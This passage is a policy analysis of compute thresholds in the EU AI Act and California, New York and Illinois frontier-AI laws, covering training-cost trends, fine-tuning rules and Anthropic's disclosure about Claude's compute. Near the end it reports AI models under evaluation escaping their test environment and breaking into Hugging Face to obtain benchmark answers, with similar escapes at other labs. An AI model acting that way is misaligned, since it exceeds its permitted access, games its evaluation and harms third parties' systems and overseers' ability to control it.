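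Hooker's point about longer computation has also held up, within limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model trained below a threshold might match models above it if its users use enough computation on each answer. A law could try to count that computation too, but then a model's status would depend on how people used it. The gains also level off. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's quality 100,000 times the usual computation would probably waste most of it.

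### The price of use and the compute for training

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of using a model to reach a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

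The price of a given level of performance fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for maths. The decline also slows after a level of performance is first reached, from 75-fold a year initially to under 5-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra while an ability is new. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit rather than better technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

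None of these rates applies to a training threshold, because a developer can often make a model cheaper to use by using more compute to train it. Under the usual scaling laws, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens is about as good as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. The smaller model needs 3.5 times less computation for each token it generates, but training it takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP against 5.9 × 10^23, 1.6 times as much. Developers have gone a long way in this direction. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models are trained on about 20 times more text per parameter than the 2022 formula for the best use of training compute gives.

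Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This is twice the rate in the worked example and more than twice the 2.8-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. At Epoch's rate, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP falls below the European threshold in about 15 months. Using the 13-fold figure by mistake would give 11 months.

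Narrow training can close a compute gap even faster. VibeThinker-1.5B's cumulative training compute was about a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's. General progress, at sixfold a year, would take about 20 months to make up that difference, but Weibo's model matched R1 on competition maths after ten months. It remained far behind R1 on science questions.

### How far behind the followers are

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 performed as well as frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025; OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

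In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag for open models of any size as the number of days between a public closed model first scoring as high and the open model becoming available for download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

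Lags are longer on other tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Private tests probably better predict how a model will do on an unfamiliar task.

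These measurements show little sign that the lead is disappearing. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Followers seem to be reaching each level a few months late while the leaders move on, as Pilz and colleagues describe, rather than catching up.

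A half-year lag does not protect against a model that is already good enough to do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open model in cybersecurity, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

These lags also don't show whether a threshold would have covered these models. Distillation helps some of them keep up with little compute, but the leading open models are not small. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. By the 6ND formula, its training compute would cross 10^25 FLOP if Amazon trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, but would stay below that with the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

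## The EU AI Act: the 10^25 line and the one-third rule for fine-tuners

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of the developer of a model such as Amazon's Ergo depend on whether training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. If it did, the developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks, rather than mostly just supply documents. A separate rule covers people who fine-tune someone else's model, but cheap fine-tunes fall far short of triggering it.

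### The two thresholds

The Act's chapter on models covers only general-purpose models, which Article 3(63) defines as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. To make this definition easier to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a training-compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a written prompt.

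Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. One of the Commission's unnamed examples has the same size and amount of training text as the Alibaba model behind DeepScaleR and VibeThinker-1.5B, which puts the Alibaba model just above that threshold. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack.

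The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model is free and open, with public parameters, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

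Article 51 adds a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Article 51(2) presumes that they do once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI counted 33 such models from 12 developers as of June 2025, Rijo reports. Their providers owe all the ordinary duties, even if the model is open, and must also:

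- notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts;
- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results or forecasts. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and it can reverse an exemption if the facts change.

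The legal standard is therefore capability relative to the frontier, and the Commission expects that level to rise. Under the wording of Article 51, a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models already counts as a model with systemic risk. But its provider does not have to notify anyone, because compute is the only trigger for notification until the Commission adopts another.

### How the EU counts compute

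For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives these examples:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
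| Training any existing parameters the model starts from | Training a reward model or value function |
| | Testing the model, or experiments that only teach the developers something |

If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. In the earlier formula for distillation, the Commission sets g at 1 for private data and 0 for public data, and t at 0 for both. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, leaving out R1's training roughly halves the total, to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

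The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name. The compute used to adjust the parameters clearly counts, since the Commission includes any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The compute used to generate the model's attempts should count towards the 10^25 threshold too, because those attempts are private data that the model is trained on.

It is less clear whether the attempts count for models without systemic risk, because the Commission's definition of training compute for those models covers only what contributes "directly" to parameter updates. Counting the attempts makes little difference for a language model if generating them takes 2 of every 8 FLOP, as in the earlier estimates. It makes much more difference for a system like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose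 each move but only 10^11 to learn from it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, argue that such self-play should count, because the games depend on the state of the model in training and have little value for any other model.

Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, just above the 10^25 line.

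### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider. The Commission considers them a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

A modifier may not know the original figure and may have no way to estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a fixed amount:

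- **Original model with systemic risk:** a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Any other general-purpose model:** a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The fallback limit can be far stricter than the one-third rule it replaces. If the original model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, the one-third limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the fallback. A modifier who added only 0.4% to the original compute could become a provider if the developer has not published enough information to estimate that compute.

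A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later training by that developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. A laboratory that doubles a model's compute with reinforcement learning has to add the extra compute to the model's total and keep its risk assessment up to date.

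The Commission defends a relative limit by arguing that training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The argument is sound for quantities of data, but the experiments with small models show that these quantities poorly predict a change in ability. In the s1 experiment, fine-tuning nearly doubled a model's AIME 2024 score with 0.0007% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Reaching the one-third limit would have taken nearly 50,000 times as much compute.

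Even a million-dollar fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b would use about a quarter of the original training compute, which is under the one-third limit. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". In its FAQ, the Commission presents the high limit as an advantage because most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

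The guidelines also don't explain how to treat successive modifications by different people. If four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute behind the version they received, the total almost triples (1.3^4 is about 2.9). But if each company compares its work only with that version, none of them becomes a provider.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a company runs 4 × 10^21 FLOP of reinforcement learning, roughly the upper estimate for DeepScaleR, and offers the resulting model in the EU. The table applies the rules to three open base models whose training compute it knows:

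| | Small base | Just below 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| One-third of that | 5.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| The run as a share of the base | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Fine-tuner's duties as a provider | none | none | none |
| Original developer's duties | copyright policy and data summary | copyright policy and data summary | all ordinary and systemic-risk duties |

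With the small base, the company would become a provider only if its run were 14 times larger. If it did not know the base model's compute, the run would still be below the fallback limit by a factor of eight. The original developer has only the light duties for open models, and the Act does not require anyone to check whether either version is dangerous. A developer that put its model on the EU market before 2 August 2025, as Alibaba did with this one, has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

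The outcome is the same for the model just below 10^25 FLOP, although this model may be close to the frontier. The reinforcement learning would push the total over the threshold only if the base were already within 0.04% of it, far less than the permitted error in the estimate. With a larger run, a modifier could start from 8 × 10^24 FLOP, add 2.5 × 10^24, which is less than a third, and finish at 1.05 × 10^25. The total would then exceed the threshold, but the modifier would not be a provider under the one-third rule and so would have no duty to report it. This gap exists for any base above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, since adding a third to that figure gives exactly 10^25. From a smaller base, a modifier would have to add more than a third to reach the threshold.

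The original provider, not the fine-tuner, has to assess the risks of the model above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should therefore test for them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

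The answers also assume that the company supplies its model commercially. Someone who privately fine-tunes a model to attack a computer network never places it on the market, so they would not be a provider however much compute they used. The Act can affect that person's project only through the duties it places on the base model's developer.

### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, capabilities, reach in the EU market and number of users.

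The provider takes on the systemic-risk duties as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider.

The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2025, but it is unclear whether it has used it. Neither the Commission's FAQ nor *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), which describes the AI Office's powers, mentions a designation.

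Designation works well for a popular or highly capable general model that took unusually little compute to train, because such a model is easy to notice and has an identifiable provider. Designation works less well against cheap fine-tunes. The Commission has to pick out a dangerous model from the very large number that people modify and publish. A model built for one harmful task may have few users and little commercial reach, so several of the criteria would count against designating it. And if its parameters are public, people may have copied it long before the Commission decides.

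More fundamentally, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, however much compute went into training it. FutureHouse's ether0, for instance, lost its general ability to follow instructions when it was trained for chemistry. The more completely a fine-tune specialises in one dangerous task, the stronger the argument that this chapter of the Act does not cover it.

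The Commission has more flexibility in applying the one-third rule. The rule comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, so the Commission could argue that a cheap fine-tune with a large effect made its developer a provider. It would then have to explain why a company should not have relied on the published figure.

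### Enforcement in 2026

Providers have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it find models that no provider has to report.

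The thresholds appear not to have changed. Rijo still gave them as 10^23 and 10^25 in October 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules depend on how a system is used. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, which would suggest a new version, but the Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), dates them to 18 July 2025.

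The AI Office's powers have not guaranteed that it learns of problems early. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, 高 reports. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access is not enough, because providers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena proposes that they disclose those choices in a common public format.

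### Proposals for modified models and a higher threshold

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six studies by outside experts in 2025 on how to apply these rules. The studies do not represent the Commission's position. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour as well as how much compute it took.

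Their preferred method scores both versions in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = Σ |original score − modified score|

The distance is 2 if fine-tuning raises one score by two levels and leaves the others unchanged, or if it raises every score by half a level. Regulators would treat the modified version as a new model once the distance passed a certain limit. Policymakers would set that limit, which the study does not specify.

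The alternative is to give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and compare their answers one by one. The measure corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance from two models of that accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means the two always agree with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.6, κ is 0.5.

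Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the domain scores because the Act is about general ability, and because the comparison of answers depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. They acknowledge that the domain scores would not flag a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks. Their preferred method therefore shares the main weakness of the one-third rule for cheap fine-tunes. Comparing answers looks more useful here, since a regulator could choose questions about biological weapons or hacking. The comparison would reveal a change in the answers, but someone would still have to establish whether the change made the model more dangerous.

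Either method requires testing after the modification, so a developer could no longer tell in advance whether the law would apply. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments on whether simpler measures, such as the compute or data used, predict the change well enough to replace the tests. The journal article *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test for separating substantial modifications from insubstantial ones.

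Erben and colleagues propose raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and think the current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, had earlier joined Koessler in defending compute as a first filter.

They accept that compute is a poor predictor of performance on individual tasks. In one experiment they cite, specialised fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a maths benchmark from 45% to 68%, with about 2% more compute. Yet their proposed counting rules would let developers omit operations from their detailed records if those operations together used less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asked for them. This exemption would cover the reinforcement learning in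 all three worked cases.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, to catch developers who understate it. The same check might also draw attention to a small model that was fine-tuned effectively, even if its developer reported the compute honestly. Raising the threshold would instead remove more models from automatic scrutiny. Of the seven models in Epoch AI's comparison of compute and capability, four are above 10^25 FLOP, but only Grok 4 is above 10^26.

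## The 10^26 line in US law and the frontier models that fall below it

California and New York already use the 10^26 FLOP threshold that Erben and colleagues proposed for the EU, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The cheap fine-tunes DeepScaleR, VibeThinker, ART·E and ether0 are all far below the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were also below it.

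### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or in floating point. It defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

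California's law adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pretraining, so a laboratory that doubled a model's compute with reinforcement learning could cross California's threshold without crossing theirs.

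The definition does not mention teacher models or synthetic data. A laboratory could train one very large model above the threshold, keep it for internal use and sell only smaller models distilled from it. As the definition is worded, only the large model would be a frontier model, provided that each smaller model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

The duties depend on the developer's revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year:

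| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | no | yes |
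| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | no | yes |

A California Assembly committee added the revenue test to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, according to its analysis. The committee set the threshold at $100 million; the final figure is $500 million. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

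These are mainly duties to disclose. A large developer must state how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release and follow that process, but the state sets no safety standard for the model to meet.

### Fine-tuned models under SB 53

A model tuned for one job may not be a foundation model, because a foundation model must meet all three parts of the definition. A narrow fine-tune of an open model usually meets the first, since its base was trained on a broad data set, and perhaps the third, since someone could retrain it for other work. The second, that the model be "designed for generality of output", is harder to meet. FutureHouse designed ether0 to answer chemistry questions, for example, and training removed much of its general ability to follow instructions. A lawyer could argue that the phrase describes the base model's design, which fine-tuning does not change, and the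 statute doesn't settle the question.

The question doesn't affect the models in the earlier sections, because their cumulative compute is far too low. It would matter for a very large model that someone had specialised in a task such as attacking computer networks. On the stricter reading, such a model could stop being a frontier model if it became worse at everything else. But if its original developer did the specialising, that developer would probably still have to publish a report, because the duty extends to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

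Whether a fine-tuner becomes a frontier developer depends on a different clause. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the 10^26 specification. This most naturally means that the fine-tuner must personally use the 10^26 operations. Someone who downloads a covered model and adds a few thousand dollars' worth of reinforcement learning has in one sense trained a frontier model, since its total training compute is above the threshold, but has used almost none of that compute.

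The table applies this reading to three open models that a second company trains further. It assumes that the result is still general enough to be a foundation model:

| Original training (FLOP) | Added by the second company | Total | Is it a frontier model? | Who is a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^23 | no | nobody |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | yes | nobody |
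| 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | the original developer |

The middle case is odd because the model legally counts as a frontier model but no one is responsible for it. The compute counted toward 10^26 includes the original training run, so a court could avoid this result by attributing the whole total to the second company. But then anyone who even briefly fine-tuned a covered model would also become a frontier developer, which would defeat the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The gap is also expensive to exploit, since the second company would spend about $14 million at the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP.

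The original developer of a covered open model may have to account for other people's fine-tunes. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks from deployment. Malicious fine-tuning is foreseeable once a developer publishes a model's parameters, so a framework that omitted it would be hard to defend. This is an inference from the definitions, and the Act does not expressly require developers to test a fine-tuned copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

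Lawmakers knew that the threshold would leave some risks uncovered. One of the Act's findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may require additional legislation. The Act also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

### The fine-tuning rule in SB 1047

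A year earlier California's legislature had passed a bill that dealt with fine-tuning explicitly. Newsom vetoed it. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model could be covered in either of two ways until 2027, when a state agency could change the compute figures:

- **Training from scratch:** more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million.
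- **Fine-tuning a covered model:** at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

A company that exceeded the second threshold became a developer with the full set of duties. That threshold was 30% of the main one, close to the EU's one-third rule, but it was a fixed amount and applied only if the base model was covered.

No cheap fine-tune would have come near that amount. The million-dollar attack that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss would use at most 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventeenth of the amount, and DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning used about 1/7,000 of it. Both base models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the rule could not have applied however much was spent on fine-tuning.

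SB 1047 did more than SB 53 about fine-tunes below the line, by placing duties on the original model's developer. The developer had to write a safety protocol explaining how its tests dealt with post-training modifications, which expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

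Read literally, the definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the clause would have covered fine-tunes between about 1.4 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP and missed all the cheaper ones, which are the ones people actually make. This may have been a drafting error, and a court might not have applied the clause literally, since the protocol had to address fine-tuning in any case.

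Newsom's objections to SB 1047 included doubts about its compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on cost and computation, or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The article responds that thresholds are the best available way to spare smaller developers the burden of regulation. The following year Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure but has no cost test or separate rule for fine-tuning.

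### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also descends from SB 1047. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, FPF reports. Weibo spent $7,800 on VibeThinker-1.5B, about 1/13,000 of that amount. Unlike SB 53, the 2025 version of RAISE forbade releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

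New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill when signing it, and FPF saw the main open question as whether the bill would be brought closer to California's law. The two laws now have much in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that both place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 had also placed them on compute providers and auditors. New York has the shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours.

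New York's original bill also explicitly included models made by distillation, which neither Californian text does. Such a clause applies to a laboratory that sells only models distilled from a covered model. It would not have covered DeepSeek's six distilled models, because R1, the model they were distilled from, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, too little to count as a frontier model under a 10^26 rule.

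Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's. It also treats as unresolved which companies California's law should cover, so if the state's current definition is wrong, other states may have copied the mistake.

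### The Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which suggests that California's definition is at least badly out of date. IT之家 reports that some of the models under the line had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less compute. The disclosure came during a wider debate about slowing AI development. 财联社's newswire report *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) says that Anthropic had also been discussing the pace of frontier development with OpenAI.

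AI labs normally keep these figures secret. McCandlish accepted that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject too important to keep them secret. Outsiders had overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and therefore how closely compute tracks capability at the frontier. McCandlish expects that relationship to weaken further as AI systems take over more of the research into better algorithms, since capabilities could then improve quickly without larger training runs.

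The threshold's failure to cover the Claude models is different from its failure to cover DeepScaleR or ART·E. The Claude models are general-purpose products from one of the richest AI companies in the world. They are the kind of model SB 53 was written for, and a lower threshold could cover them again.

Anthropic must still publish a safety framework under SB 53. "Most" implies that some Claude models did exceed 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer. But the Act requires transparency reports and incident reports only for models above the line, so Anthropic does not have to produce either for a Claude model below it. According to the Act's findings, major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily before it passed. The public loses little information as long as they continue to do so, but it has no legal guarantee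 that they will.

It is unclear which models fall below the line. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that several versions of Claude Opus are below 10^26 FLOP and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models are above it. If so, the threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models but misses the tier below them. Nesov also expects Anthropic's next large model to take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These are an outsider's estimates, based partly on prices and chip speeds.

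Other comments considered what the disclosure means for treaties. Several proposals for an international slowdown rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, assuming that nobody could train a dangerous model elsewhere. backslashN feared that this assumption would soon be false, or already was. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and training methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, a very large amount for a secret project.

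McCandlish supports keeping a compute threshold but argued that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than its competitors. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would newly count as a frontier model, while a rival's model with similar abilities that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP already does. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than other laboratories, but no one outside those laboratories can see their figures.

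If the threshold were cut tenfold, to 10^25 operations, gains in training efficiency would also offset the cut in about 15 months, at the rate Epoch AI estimates. Even at first, the lower threshold would not cover Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-235B or gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

### What SB 53 missed at Hugging Face

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the benchmark they were working on, according to a California Assembly hearing paper. McCandlish argued that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation, IT之家 reports.

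The state's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That is a threshold of harm, and the statute sets it high. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
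2. A catastrophic risk materialises. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

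Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, so only the fourth description could fit. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" an escape from the test, so the exception may not have applied. The state would still have had to find that the models deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe was materially greater. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP could have done the same thing without creating a clear duty to report it. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have made the duty clear, however much compute was used to train the models involved. OpenAI has not disclosed that amount.

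In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the incident rule in SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

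State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that vetoing SB 1047 had been a mistake. SB 1047 did define an incident more broadly than SB 53. An event qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured, and one of the listed causes was a covered model autonomously doing something no user had requested. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. But SB 1047 would not have covered efficiently trained models any better. At the 2024 price, its $100 million cost test corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would have missed everything that SB 53 misses and slightly more.

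### California's November 2026 review

On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on stronger rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He asked for recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors stationed inside AI companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). California had recently passed a law that lets the state accredit independent verifiers but does not require developers to use one.

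The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official announcement, lists its main proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
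- Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare tested ways of shutting a model down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

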